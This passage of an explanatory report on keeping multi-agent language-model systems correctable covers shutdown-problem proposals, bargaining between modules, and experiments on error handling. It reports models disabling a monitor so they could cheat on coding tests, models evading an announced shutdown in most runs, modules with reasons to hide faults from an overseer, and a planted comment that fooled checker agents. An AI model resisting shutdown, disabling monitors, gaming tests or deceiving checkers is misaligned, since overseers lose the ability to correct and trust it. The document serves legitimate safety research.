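| Press the button first, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 8 | 9 |

Going straight and accepting requests is the best choice under the new goal, though it was the worst under the old one because the agent might be shut down before reaching the target. The new goal also gives no weight to rewards from later actions, so the agent gains nothing by preserving its current goal.

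An agent with this goal could still build a helper that resists shutdown. Hudson's recursive version therefore penalises any action that creates an agent which is not corrigible or would create others that are not. The penalty must exceed the difference in value between the best and worst actions. If values run from 0 to 10, a penalty of 11 puts the most useful forbidden action at −1, below every permitted one. The agent also gets the power to refuse requests on its helpers' behalf, so it has no reason to avoid creating helpers that accept correction. Applying the original method to the penalised goal then rewards the agent for not using that power. Hudson proves that the resulting agent is corrigible through all later generations and loses no performance, relative to the penalised goal, as long as no request arrives.

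The proof depends on several assumptions. The designer has to know which actions create resistant agents, and Hudson suggests approximating these as actions that train a neural network on a resistant goal. Refusing a request must carry no penalty for the agent, while every other way of blocking it must carry at least a small one. The original goal must not include its own survival as an end in itself. An action must also have the same effects whatever goal the agent has.

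That last assumption is doubtful when modules react to one another. Builder might bargain differently if it knows that Guard will accept new instructions, for example by lobbying the release manager to change those instructions. The list of forbidden actions also omits a danger specific to bargaining. A deal between Builder and Budget doesn't train a network, but it can create a coalition that resists a stop.

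Hudson tested the basic recipe on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the instructions also mentioned a way to disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73.4% of the time without the transformed goal and 1.0% of the time with it. With the transformed goal, they still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, so the transformation made them accept correction without making them behave well. The experiments did not involve agents creating other agents, so only the proof supports the recursive version.

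### Ranked safety values

Nayebi's approach adds safety values above whatever task an agent has. An assistant scores its actions on five measures, in descending order of weight:

- *Deference*: it waits for human approval and neither acts alone nor switches itself off.
- *Switch access*: it leaves the chance that the off switch works unchanged.
- *Truthfulness*: everything it tells the human is true.
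- *Caution*: it avoids actions that would change how well it could serve a range of other goals.
- *Task*: it does its ordinary job.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum, and the ranking holds because the weights are far enough apart. Suppose the weights are 400, 200, 100, 50 and 1, and the task score can range from −10 to 10. Deference scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so acting without approval lowers the sum by 800 points. Moving from the worst score to the best on all four other measures would add only 470, so no task is valuable enough to make disobedience worthwhile.

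Getting features to users would become Builder's fifth value. Builder could still disagree with Guard about releases, but it would wait for the manager to decide. The drawback is that Nayebi's ideal assistant waits whenever it can, so in a system with hundreds of modules, the manager would face hundreds of requests and might start approving them without reading them.

Nayebi requires every helper agent that the assistant creates to inherit the five values exactly. One theorem limits the chance of a safety failure over many rounds even if the assistant has learned the values imperfectly. But the theorem assumes certain safety margins, and its definitions imply that these can exist only if the assistant values each round at less than a ninth of the one before. Larger weights do not help, because the required margins grow with them. If that ratio is one tenth, the limit on the chance of failure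 rises about tenfold with each extra round. The guarantee is therefore of little use for long tasks, although the single-round version avoids this problem.

Nayebi also wants the human to end up better off, which corrigibility alone does not ensure. That result requires a *vigilant* human, who switches the assistant off whenever its proposed action would do more harm than stopping. A release manager who studies one release in ten is not vigilant in this sense. The result also requires that stopping be harmless on average at the start.

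An attacker might rewrite a module so that it no longer has the five values. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the corrigibility conditions. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves exactly when another program finishes running, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will finish. An overseer can still check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps, or restrict the system to designs simple enough to verify.

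### Why the modules never agree to halt

Builder, Guard and Budget all prefer any plan to a halt, so no Pareto-efficient agreement among them includes a halt, whatever their bargaining power. This is also true of lotteries, because if an agreement included a 10% chance of a halt, moving that 10% to a staged release would benefit all three.

Suppose the overseer, here the release manager, also takes part in the bargaining. The manager has found a serious fault and values a halt at 10 and every kind of release at 0.

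| Outcome | Builder | Guard | Budget | Overseer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast release | 10 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Staged release | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Full audit | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A halt is now Pareto-efficient, since any move away from it makes the overseer worse off. But this only means that the parties could agree to it. A halt would lose a majority vote by three to one, and a fast release would beat it by 18 to 10 on total utility.

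Suppose instead that every party has a veto and the system halts if they fail to agree. The overseer gets 10 by refusing everything, and less from any plan or any lottery that includes one. It therefore refuses, and the system stops whether or not the modules consent.

If a fast release is already running and continues until everyone agrees to change it, the same veto works against the overseer. Builder would block a halt, which would cut its payoff from 10 to 0. It would also block a staged release or an audit, because it gets the most from the fast release. Even Guard would block a halt, since the table gives it 1 from the fast release and 0 from stopping. The overseer could not compensate the modules for a halt, because they would lose 18 points between them and the overseer would gain only 10.

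The two cases have the same utilities and voting rule but different disagreement points, meaning the outcome if no agreement is reached. A seat and a veto let the overseer stop the system only if the system stops by default. Once an action is under way, the default can switch from stopping to continuing without anyone voting for the change. One safeguard is to approve a release for a fixed period, after which it ends unless everyone, including the overseer, renews it.

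The argument holds only if a failed negotiation halts the system, which requires a mechanism that the modules cannot alter. The overseer must also find the fault in time, since stopping a release does not undo harm to users who already have it. Finally, no module must be able to change the default or go ahead while the negotiation continues.

Halting by default has two drawbacks. First, if every module also has a veto, any of them can seek concessions by threatening to stop the system. Second, although the modules cannot block a stop, they all have a reason to keep the overseer from discovering the fault that would require one. If they would otherwise have agreed on a staged release, discovery lowers Builder's payoff by 6, Guard's by 6 and Budget's by 5.

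### A committee that doesn't care about the button

Some researchers have hoped to use vetoes to remove an AI system's incentive to interfere with shutdown. The idea builds on John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?*, which describes a committee that keeps whichever pizza it has because any change would displease one member. From the outside, the committee looks like a single agent with *incomplete preferences*, meaning that for some pairs of options, it ranks neither above the other.

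Having no preference here differs from being indifferent, because an indifferent agent would be willing to swap one pizza for the other and back again, while the committee refuses both swaps. Wentworth argued that any preferences without cycles can be represented by some committee of this kind. He gave the example of financial markets, which have no preference between different distributions of wealth because traders will not simply give their wealth to one another.

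In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. An agent will try to prevent the press if it expects to do better with the button unpressed, and to cause it if it expects to do better after a press. An agent with complete preferences leaves the button alone only if it values the two prospects exactly equally, so even the slightest improvement to either one gives it a reason to interfere.

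A gap in the agent's preferences is more robust than indifference, because the agent still prefers neither option after one is slightly improved. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have no preference between histories of different lengths, but to prefer better histories to worse ones of the same length. The resulting agent resembles a committee with one member for each possible shutdown time, who cares only about how well things go if shutdown comes then.

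Thorstad objects that agents with Thornley's preferences perform badly when it would be useful to keep working. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins on a grid and can extend its life from two steps to five by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins. An agent with Thornley's preferences chooses at random between the short life and the long one, no matter how many coins the longer life would bring. This weaker performance may be acceptable for an agent that could do great harm, but less so for one that tidies up code.

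### Would the members trade their vetoes away?

Wentworth later changed his mind about incomplete preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that members of a veto committee would sign contracts giving up some of their vetoes, turning the committee into an ordinary utility maximiser.

| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
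| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they can only get pepperoni by first swapping mushroom for anchovy, they stay with mushroom, because John vetoes that swap and David would veto the next one, from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose that over 100 evenings John and David would have mushroom pizza 50 times and anchovy 50 times. John agrees to let 20 of the mushroom pizzas become anchovy, and David agrees to let 20 of the anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. They still have anchovy 50 times, but now have mushroom 30 times and pepperoni 20 times. David's total utility rises from 200 to 220 and John's from 150 to 170. Wentworth and Lorell describe a general method that uses random draws to keep the amount of the disputed option constant while both members gain, though they prove nothing as specific as this example.

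If members keep making such deals until none would help, the committee's preferences have no important gaps left. An agent that relied on those gaps to ignore its shutdown button would then care about the button. Wentworth and Lorell list weak points in their argument. It assumes that members expect the same offers, and that they ignore the future when trading but plan ahead when signing contracts. The contracts may also need to adapt as members learn more.

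Thornley replied that an agent with incomplete preferences need not follow the veto rule. It can look ahead, see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, and accept both swaps. This agent never ends up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, so it gains nothing from a contract and its preferences stay incomplete. An agent that cannot look ahead would miss the pepperoni, but it would not know this and so would feel no pressure to change. A far-sighted designer or training process might still fill the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences. Thornley takes this as a reason to be careful in training, not as proof that capable agents must end up with complete preferences.

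Critics answered that an agent following this rule may fill in its preferences over time, because each choice commits it to a ranking. They add that an agent can behave as if its preferences were complete even if the preferences its decision rule takes as input have gaps, and its behaviour determines what happens to the shutdown button. Defenders have a formal result showing that such an agent cannot predictably do better by its own standards by choosing a different sequence of actions. This answers the charge that incomplete preferences are wasteful, but leaves open whether training can produce them and whether they will keep an agent neutral about shutdown.

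Thornley's reply is also weaker for a system of separate modules than for a single agent. A single agent can carry out a plan that ends with the pepperoni. But once David has his anchovy pizza, he has no reason to give it up unless something holds him to his promise, and John knows this. Modules can therefore trade away their vetoes only if they can make binding deals. An overseer who provides software to enforce promises, as the release parliament required, also makes it easier for modules to trade away the vetoes that keep the system stoppable.

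Wentworth and Lorell later proposed a committee that would not depend on incomplete preferences. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* gives an agent two subagents, each with a veto. One plans as though nobody will press the shutdown button, and the other, the shutdown subagent, plans as though somebody will, whatever either of them does. Neither has a reason to manipulate the button, because each treats the outcome as fixed. They can also make a deal in which each gives the other full control in the case it considers impossible, so the shutdown subagent takes over if someone presses the button. The proposal also aims for the agent to build only helpers that treat the button the same way.

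Bargaining alone does not ensure that the whole system can be stopped or corrected. In *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, A.H. (2024) tried to get a corrigible agent from the Nash solution and failed. Wentworth replied that the attempt lacked the two fixed assumptions about the shutdown button that remove the incentive to manipulate it. Designers would therefore have to give modules beliefs about the button that no evidence can change, even though the evidence against them may be plain. Nobody has a reliable way to do that with a language model.

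### Two agents and an off switch

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a different reason for an agent to accept shutdown. In their *off-switch game*, the agent wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. If the human usually knows better, the agent has good reason to let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose a defending agent in a computer network has two possible actions. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the first is worth 10 and the second 0, and a 30% chance that the reverse is true. If it acts alone, it picks the first action, which has an expected value of 7. If it asks a human who picks the better action with probability *p*, the expected value is 10*p*, so it should ask if *p* is above 0.7. An agent that is 55% confident should ask even if the human is right only 60% of the time.

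*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the game to two agents. Each can take either of two actions or ask the human to choose for it. The human follows a fixed strategy and does not try to outguess the agents. In a Nash equilibrium, neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone. The pair counts as corrigible only if the game has a single Nash equilibrium and both agents ask the human in it. If there were more than one, the agents might settle on an equilibrium in which they do not ask.

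If each agent's best action does not depend on what the other does, both ask the human when they are uncertain enough and think the human is rational enough, as one would expect. This can change when the agents might be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each one's best move depends on the other's. Dable-Heath and colleagues found conditions under which an agent became less willing to ask as the human became more rational. They also found conditions under which both agents still asked, which a designer could aim for. But adding a better-informed overseer to a system with conflicting goals may make some modules defer less.

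In another version, only one agent, the defender, can ask the human, and the other agent is an adversary. If the defender believes that the human is fully rational and shares its interests, it asks whenever it is uncertain about the relevant payoffs. If it expects the human to choose at random, it never does better by asking than by acting alone.

These conditions fit a network defender better than they fit Builder. Builder is certain that it prefers a fast release and knows that the manager may choose something else, so asking can only lower its score. Uncertainty about how to serve the overseer makes a module defer, but Builder serves its own subgoal. For the argument to apply, designers would have to give Builder the goal of doing what the manager wants, with speed only as a first guess at what that is.

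### When, and on whose order?

A system in which any module stops whenever it receives a stop message is easy to sabotage. Builder could send one to Guard just before a release. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem is useful here because it requires an agent to shut down on request, and not to try to prevent the request, only in specified circumstances. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its goals competently. For the release system, the circumstances could include any request from the manager over a channel that the modules cannot use.

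Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, since an agent that is about to cause a disaster should encourage someone to stop it. The ban still has a purpose among rival modules. Guard should be free to report a real flaw that leads the manager to stop Builder, but it should not invent one.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that it is hard to build competent agents that will stop before they cause a catastrophe. He argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out how being asked to stop can change what an agent does. A dog may prefer to eat something foul and still drop it on command. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing would be harmful, which gives an agent that cares about harm a new reason to stop. The objection is fair for such an agent. But Builder's utilities depend only on how soon features reach users, so it would learn from the request that the manager objects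 and still prefer the fast release.

Thorstad considers the shutdown experiments less alarming than they first appear. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next step would shut the model down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply.

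Those models each worked alone and are no longer the latest. But clear wording made a difference, and this matters for hierarchies because explanations are easily lost at handoffs. A manager's shutdown order may give the reason, the priority and how to carry it out. If the modules in between shorten it to a notice that the next step will end the run, the last module receives roughly the message after which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 usually evaded shutdown.

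## Which arrangement catches errors and shows where they came from?

To stop a system in time, an overseer must first learn that something has gone wrong. Three experiments compared how well different arrangements of language-model modules cope with errors, and their main results seem to conflict. Hierarchies did better in two of them, but in the third a hierarchy failed almost every time.

The modules in all three experiments shared a goal, except those that researchers sabotaged. Modules that debated were comparing answers to the same question. The peer debate results are therefore not evidence about bargaining between modules such as Builder and Guard.

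### Ordinary mistakes

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), which included financial analysis, web research, software repair and crafting items in the game Minecraft. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of them from 2025, and tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Every arrangement had the same tools and total budget.

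In the simplest arrangement, one module works alone. *Independent* modules work in parallel, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. Under *peer debate*, modules exchange messages in rounds until they reach a consensus. Under *central coordination*, an orchestrator divides the task and checks the workers' output before combining it. The *hybrid* has an orchestrator but also lets workers message one another.

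| Arrangement | Average success rate | Failure rate relative to one module | Extra turns | Amplification estimated from logs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One module | 46.6% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent modules | 37.0% | 1.18 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Peer debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Central coordination | 46.3% | 1.01 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 515% | 5.1 |

The last column estimates, from the text in the logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. It does not compare error rates. A single module already failed 53.4% of the tasks, so no arrangement could fail 17.2 times as often. The estimates are also hard to interpret, because independent modules score worst even though Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them.

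The ratio of error rates, which is what "error amplification" usually means, is far smaller. Kim and colleagues give a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3, and their average success rates imply the slightly lower values in the third column. Independent modules failed about 18% more often than one module, while debate and central coordination left the overall failure rate almost unchanged.

Checking reduced factual errors. Arrangements with an orchestrator or peer debate made 22.7% fewer on average than a single module, while independent modules made 4.6% more. The benefit of checking depended on the kind of error.

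| Kind of error | One module | Independent | Peer debate | Central coordination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Failed coordination | none | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Debate corrects errors because each module can challenge the others' claims. An orchestrator is better than debate at restoring omitted information, probably because it receives every worker's findings. The hybrid had both kinds of check but also the most coordination failures, at 12.4%.

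Fewer factual errors did not produce more successes overall, because coordination used up budget that the modules needed for the task. In Minecraft, a single module can look up a recipe, arrange the ingredients and craft the item in three turns. When an orchestrator gave these steps to separate workers, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 28.2%. Financial analysis is easier to divide, since one worker can read company filings while another follows the news. Central coordination raised the success rate on that task from 34.9% to 63.1%, and peer debate raised it to 60.9%.

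Kim and colleagues' statistical model of these results explains about 37% of the variation in performance on combinations it was not fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler model that uses only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of modules explains 36%. Amplification was not a significant predictor on its own, but this is a weak test because each arrangement has a single amplification figure for all tasks. The full model is more useful for choosing between arrangements. It correctly predicted the best one for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 54% for a model based on capability alone.

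### How many errors does an orchestrator catch?

A simple model can estimate the checker's detection rate from figures like these. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, treats an orchestrator as a hub that detects each worker's error with a fixed probability *d*. Each of *n* workers errs independently with probability *p*, and a single undetected error makes the whole task fail. The task then fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ without a hub and 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ with one.

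When errors are rare, a hub that catches a share *d* of them multiplies the chance of failure by about 1 − *d*. Errors are amplified 4.4 times under central coordination and 17.2 times with independent modules. The ratio is about 0.26, which implies that the hub catches about 74% of errors. With three workers that each err 5% of the time, such a hub would cut the chance of failure from 14.3% to about 3.9%.

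This estimate is probably much too high, because it uses figures for extra work in a formula for failure rates. In the model, *n* independent workers can fail at most *n* times as often as one worker, so a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 workers, but the teams in the main experiment had no more than four.

The average success rates lead to a very different estimate. Independent modules failed 63.0% of tasks and centrally coordinated ones 53.7%. With three workers, the model fits these figures if each worker errs about 28% of the time and the hub catches about 20% of the errors. If the hub caught that share of errors in the example above, the chance of failure would fall only from 14.3% to 11.5%. This estimate also has a weakness, because it counts performance lost to coordination as errors the hub missed.

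Both calculations also assume that *d* stays constant as the team grows, which is doubtful on a fixed budget. Kim and colleagues extrapolate from about 7 turns for one module to about 157 for ten, which would leave the orchestrator much less of that budget to examine each report.

A weak orchestrator doesn't always ruin a team's results. In a web research test, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator, for all three companies' models. The test measured how often teams found the right answer, not how many of the workers' errors the orchestrator caught, so it doesn't show that a cheap model can check the work of expensive ones. In another test, centrally coordinated teams of mixed models scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model.

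### One sabotaged module

Earlier work tested a harder case, in which one module is consistently faulty. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, sabotaged one agent in each of six existing systems. In some runs they rewrote the agent's instructions to make it produce subtle mistakes. In others they altered its messages directly, usually replacing a fifth of the lines. The other agents did not know about the sabotage. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, translating and judging texts.

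Two of the systems were chains, in which each agent passes its work to the next. Two were flat, with agents that talk to one another in both directions, and two were hierarchies. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 5.5 points in the hierarchies, 10.5 in the flat systems and 23.7 in the chains. Huang and colleagues report these point drops as percentages, but the actual percentage drops are about 9%, 17% and 39%. The averages cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are several generations old, so the drops may be larger or smaller for current models.

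Duplicated work may explain the ranking as much as authority does. One of the two systems classed as hierarchies is a debate in which two agents answer the same question and a judge decides between them. If one debater is sabotaged, the judge can still choose the other's sound answer. In the chains, the sabotaged agent was the only one writing the code. Huang and colleagues themselves attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a top agent that sees several versions of the answer.

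A smaller test came closer to isolating the effect of a leader, because it used four agents in both arrangements. On maths problems, a leader with three workers scored 36 without sabotage, and 30 or 28 with it, depending on the method. When all four agents exchanged answers as equals, the score fell from 28 to 20 or 16. Having a leader therefore reduced the loss from sabotage by only 2 to 4 points.

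A hierarchy is also more exposed to faults at the top. When altered messages caused the faults, one system's maths score fell from 28 to 20 with a faulty problem-solver, to 14 with a faulty solver and critic, and to 12 with a faulty solver and planner. When rewritten instructions made the solver and planner faulty, the score was 2. If the release system behaved similarly, a faulty orchestrator would do more damage than a faulty Builder or Guard.

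Checkers that only read code can be easy to fool. A comment claiming that the bug was already fixed could lead agents in all six systems to accept code that was still wrong. Guard would avoid this mistake by also running the code.

In one chain of agents, sabotage cut the coding score from 76.2 to 43.3. Instructing the agents to challenge each other's work raised it to 70.7, and an additional inspector that reviewed every message brought it to 75.0. Ichihashi and colleagues' monitoring chain does not use such challenges from lower levels.

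The remedy might work less well on a module with its own subgoal, such as Builder. Agents running on GPT-3.5 tended to lose track of their instructions to make mistakes once other agents asked them for corrections, whereas Builder would have a lasting reason to defend its code.

### A damaged message

Errors can also arise between two modules that are both working properly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, deliberately lost, delayed, shortened or altered messages in an experiment with more than 29,000 runs. They used 100 tasks and three language models, arranged in three layouts:

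- In the *sequential* layout, a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and a final module decides.
- In the *hierarchical* layout, one supervisor instructs one worker, checks its evidence and decides.
- The *flat* layout is the sequential one with an extra path that carries a copy of the worker's evidence straight to the final module.

In runs with a deliberate fault, the flat layout succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the sequential layout and 3.2% for the hierarchy. These figures don't measure success rates in everyday use. A run with a correct answer could still count as a failure if the evidence for that answer had not arrived.

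The choice of faults favoured the flat layout, because five of the six main fault types occurred when the worker handed over its evidence, which is where the extra path begins. When that message was lost, the flat layout's success rate was about 66 percentage points above that of either alternative. When the fault occurred earlier, as the worker received its request or a tool's result, the layouts differed by less than one percentage point, because the same information was then damaged or missing on both paths.

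Some runs recovered because a module retrieved data again. On tasks in a website's administration pages, Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs, using the sequential and hierarchical layouts, in which a tool's result had been lost. In 82 of these runs, the modules later received another table of data, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed. When the fault instead affected the final handover of evidence, no module used a tool again, and every run failed.

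In matched comparisons, switching to the flat layout rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed runs, while switching language models rescued between 0.2% and 4.5%.

### Checkers and second paths

The three experiments use similar names for different arrangements and expose them to different kinds of trouble.

| Experiment | What goes wrong | "Central" or "hierarchical" | "Peer" or "flat" |
|---|---|---|---|
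| Kim and colleagues | Modules make their own mistakes | An orchestrator checks several workers | Modules debate until they agree |
| Huang and colleagues | One agent makes planted mistakes | A judge or critic works with several agents | Agents talk in both directions |
| Zhou and colleagues | A message is lost, late, incomplete or wrong | One supervisor checks one worker | A chain has a second path for evidence |

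A checker helps when bad content reaches it and it can recognise the problem, for example by comparing a second answer. If a message is lost, the checker has nothing to check, but a second path can help. A second path doesn't correct a worker's mistake, because both paths carry the same content. The hierarchy that did so badly had only one worker to provide an answer and one path for its evidence.

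A designer can combine the two protections. In the release example, the orchestrator could check Guard's report, and Guard's original test results could also go directly to the release manager. The manager would not need to read them all, because a simple program could flag any difference between the results and the orchestrator's summary.

The hybrid arrangement performed poorly, which suggests that adding too much communication can be harmful. But its workers talked to one another, whereas a one-way copy of the evidence requires no extra discussion. However, copying the evidence would also pass on any false reports from Guard.

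### Failures that raise no alarm

In the experiment with damaged messages, a *silent failure* is a run that continues with no immediate sign of trouble and then fails. Silent failures made up 51.6% of the failures that remained under the flat layout and 18.1% of those under the hierarchy. These shares are misleading on their own because the hierarchy failed much more often. Among runs with complete records, 94.7% failed under the hierarchy and 32.1% under the flat layout, which gives the following results per 1,000 runs.

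| Result | Hierarchical layout | Flat layout |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success | 53 | 679 |
| Visible failure | 776 | 155 |
| Silent failure | 171 | 166 |

The second path removed most visible failures but hardly any silent ones, which were almost equally common in both layouts. An overseer who judged the layouts by their alarms would think the flat one was five times as safe.

The flat layout's larger share of silent failures is not a reason to prefer the hierarchy. If no successful run raised an alarm, 76% of the quiet runs under the hierarchy were failures, compared with 20% under the flat layout. Both figures would be far lower in ordinary use, where most messages arrive intact. An overseer of either layout should investigate the alarms and also inspect a sample of quiet runs.

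Incomplete messages caused most of the silent failures. Failures that followed from a message missing part of its content were silent 76.2% of the time, compared with 26.3% for altered content and none for a lost handover of evidence. An incomplete message can look normal to the next module, which would be left waiting if the whole message were missing. In one run, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but nothing the verifier had received could support it.

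The second path gave little protection against such messages on some tasks. Under the flat layout, incomplete evidence caused every software repair run to fail, while altered evidence caused only 3.1% to fail. On shopping tasks, altered evidence did more harm, causing 99.6% of runs to fail, compared with 53.0% for incomplete evidence. An overseer therefore has to know which information a task depends on before deciding what to check.

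Zhou and colleagues also tested two remedies on 106 failed runs. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates rescued 67.9% of them. Checking the evidence and fetching it again when it was incomplete or inconsistent rescued the other 32.1%. No run was rescued by both remedies, so neither could replace the other. Fetching the evidence again stopped working when the same fault affected every route it could arrive by.

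Good final results can hide bad checking. In one set of tests, the flat layout completed every task despite the faults, but in 97.2% of the runs a module had accepted incorrect evidence. An overseer who saw only the results would have no reason to repair the verifier, and might later remove the second path that was making up for its mistakes.

### Finding the source of a failure

An overseer can know that a run failed without knowing which module caused the failure. The same symptom can have several causes. When Zhou and colleagues delayed network traffic by a fixed amount, the receiving module received a late message in 58.3% of runs and got a timeout in the other 41.7%. Lost data and broken connections also produced timeouts. To trace a fault, the researchers kept each message as sent and as delivered, and compared the run with a fault-free run.

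Investigators can use failure taxonomies as a common vocabulary. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published one that sorts 14 ways multi-agent systems fail into three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. People who applied the categories to the same logs agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

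A category can describe a failure accurately without showing where it began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines a case in which one module gave an example of a program's output, along with a caveat. A later handoff merged the example with a real observation and dropped the caveat. The verifier accepted the result as a completed test, and the run ended. Under Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, this counts as disobeying a role and withholding information, but neither label identifies the handoff where the example became a test result.

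Following the claim from step to step suggests a repair: the system could require every claim that something has been tested to point to a record of the test, and not finish until every required check has run. In the release system, this would stop the orchestrator from changing "Guard expects the tests to pass" to "the tests passed".

Another case in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* began when an agent changed an entry in a shared directory instead of searching it for the right person. The agent then sent a message to the wrong user and spent 81 turns waiting. The duplicate name and the wrong recipient were both visible in the record, but the system had no check for either, so better logging would not have helped. The system needed a limit on who could change the directory, a check on the recipient, and a rule for reporting stalled tasks to someone.

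Language models cannot yet reliably trace failures from such records. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released *Who&When*, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best automated results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step. Newer models may do better, but an overseer should test these tools on failures with known causes before using them to assign blame.

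None of the three architecture experiments measured how easy failures are to trace, though each arrangement's structure gives some indication. Errors are easiest to trace in independent modules, which never influence one another, but these modules also make the most errors. An orchestrator with ten workers has ten channels to inspect, whereas ten modules that all debate each other have 45. A debated answer may also combine claims that several modules have revised in turn.

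Central coordination loses much of this advantage if the orchestrator merges reports without recording where each part came from. A release manager could then trace an error only to the orchestrator's summary.

### A shared written record

One way to keep a record of each module's work is to have modules communicate through files instead of direct messages. *pAI-Econ-claude* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for developing economic theories in which each module writes its work to a named file in a shared workspace. The next module reads that file and writes its own. A human can inspect or edit any file before the next module starts. This is a version of an older design called a *blackboard*, in which programs coordinate through a common store of information.

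Separate files preserve decisions that a finished document would hide. A paper built on the wrong kind of economic model can still look convincing, but an earlier file may show which alternatives the system rejected and why. A list of unproved steps may also reveal gaps hidden by the paper's polished prose.

Nine checking modules, called gates, read the files. A pass means only that a gate did not find the fault it was looking for. Zhu and colleagues do not let gates certify work as correct, because each gate is a language model and may make the mistakes it is supposed to catch. When a gate finds a fault, it pauses the work, explains the problem and recommends a stage to return to. The human can accept the recommendation, override it with a recorded reason, edit the file or end the run.

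The human also reviews the work at scheduled points where a mistake would be hard to reverse. For example, the system always stops before settling on the *equilibrium concept*, which defines what counts as a stable outcome in the economic model, because every later result depends on it. A release manager could likewise review the decision to make a version public more carefully than the wording of its release notes.

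Zhu and colleagues compared papers from this system with papers from an ordinary session without gates, on five topics. Two evaluators who did not know which was which preferred the gated version on four topics and the ordinary one on the fifth. The gated papers had a lower average failure severity (1.16 versus 1.58) and a higher usefulness rating (3.10 versus 2.60).

The evidence is thin, because if the two methods were equally good, the gated one would still win at least four of five comparisons about 19% of the time. But the records explain some of the results. In the case with the largest gain, one gate rejected a false claim that a market was a monopoly, and a later review led to the correction of a false claim about who would benefit from a policy. In the case the gated system lost, it had oversimplified the economic mechanism without fixing the main mathematical errors.

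A shared record also creates a common point of failure, as the altered directory shows. If Builder can overwrite Guard's test results, every module that reads them later will work from the false version. The workspace should therefore keep old versions and record each entry's author, the files it relied on, and who had authority to approve it. These records would show that Builder had changed the file, but they would not reveal a flaw that Builder had noticed and never written down.

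## What do AI agents do when they are left to bargain?

Bargaining theorems describe parties that know what they want and pursue it consistently. Language models may do neither, so experiments are a better guide to how they will bargain. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) made coding agents compete for time on a single computer. Each agent had its own program to finish and gained nothing from another's success. The results are therefore more relevant to modules such as Builder and Guard than those of experiments in which all the modules share a goal. But the agents disagreed only about who should use the computer and when, whereas Builder and Guard disagree about what the company should release.

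### Five agents and one computer

Each agent receives a working program and its documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. It may not decompile the program, so it can learn what the program does only by reading the documentation and running the program. An early version of the experiment used well-known software repair tasks, but one model copied the published fixes instead of working them out.

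Five agents share one computer, and only one can use it at a time. In the basic version, each agent works on up to four programs in a row. It has 25 minutes for each program, and its credits reset to 1,000 at the start of each one. Waiting in the queue uses up an agent's time, but negotiating does not. Each turn on the computer can last at most five minutes, so agents have to negotiate repeatedly.

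A round of negotiation has four steps:

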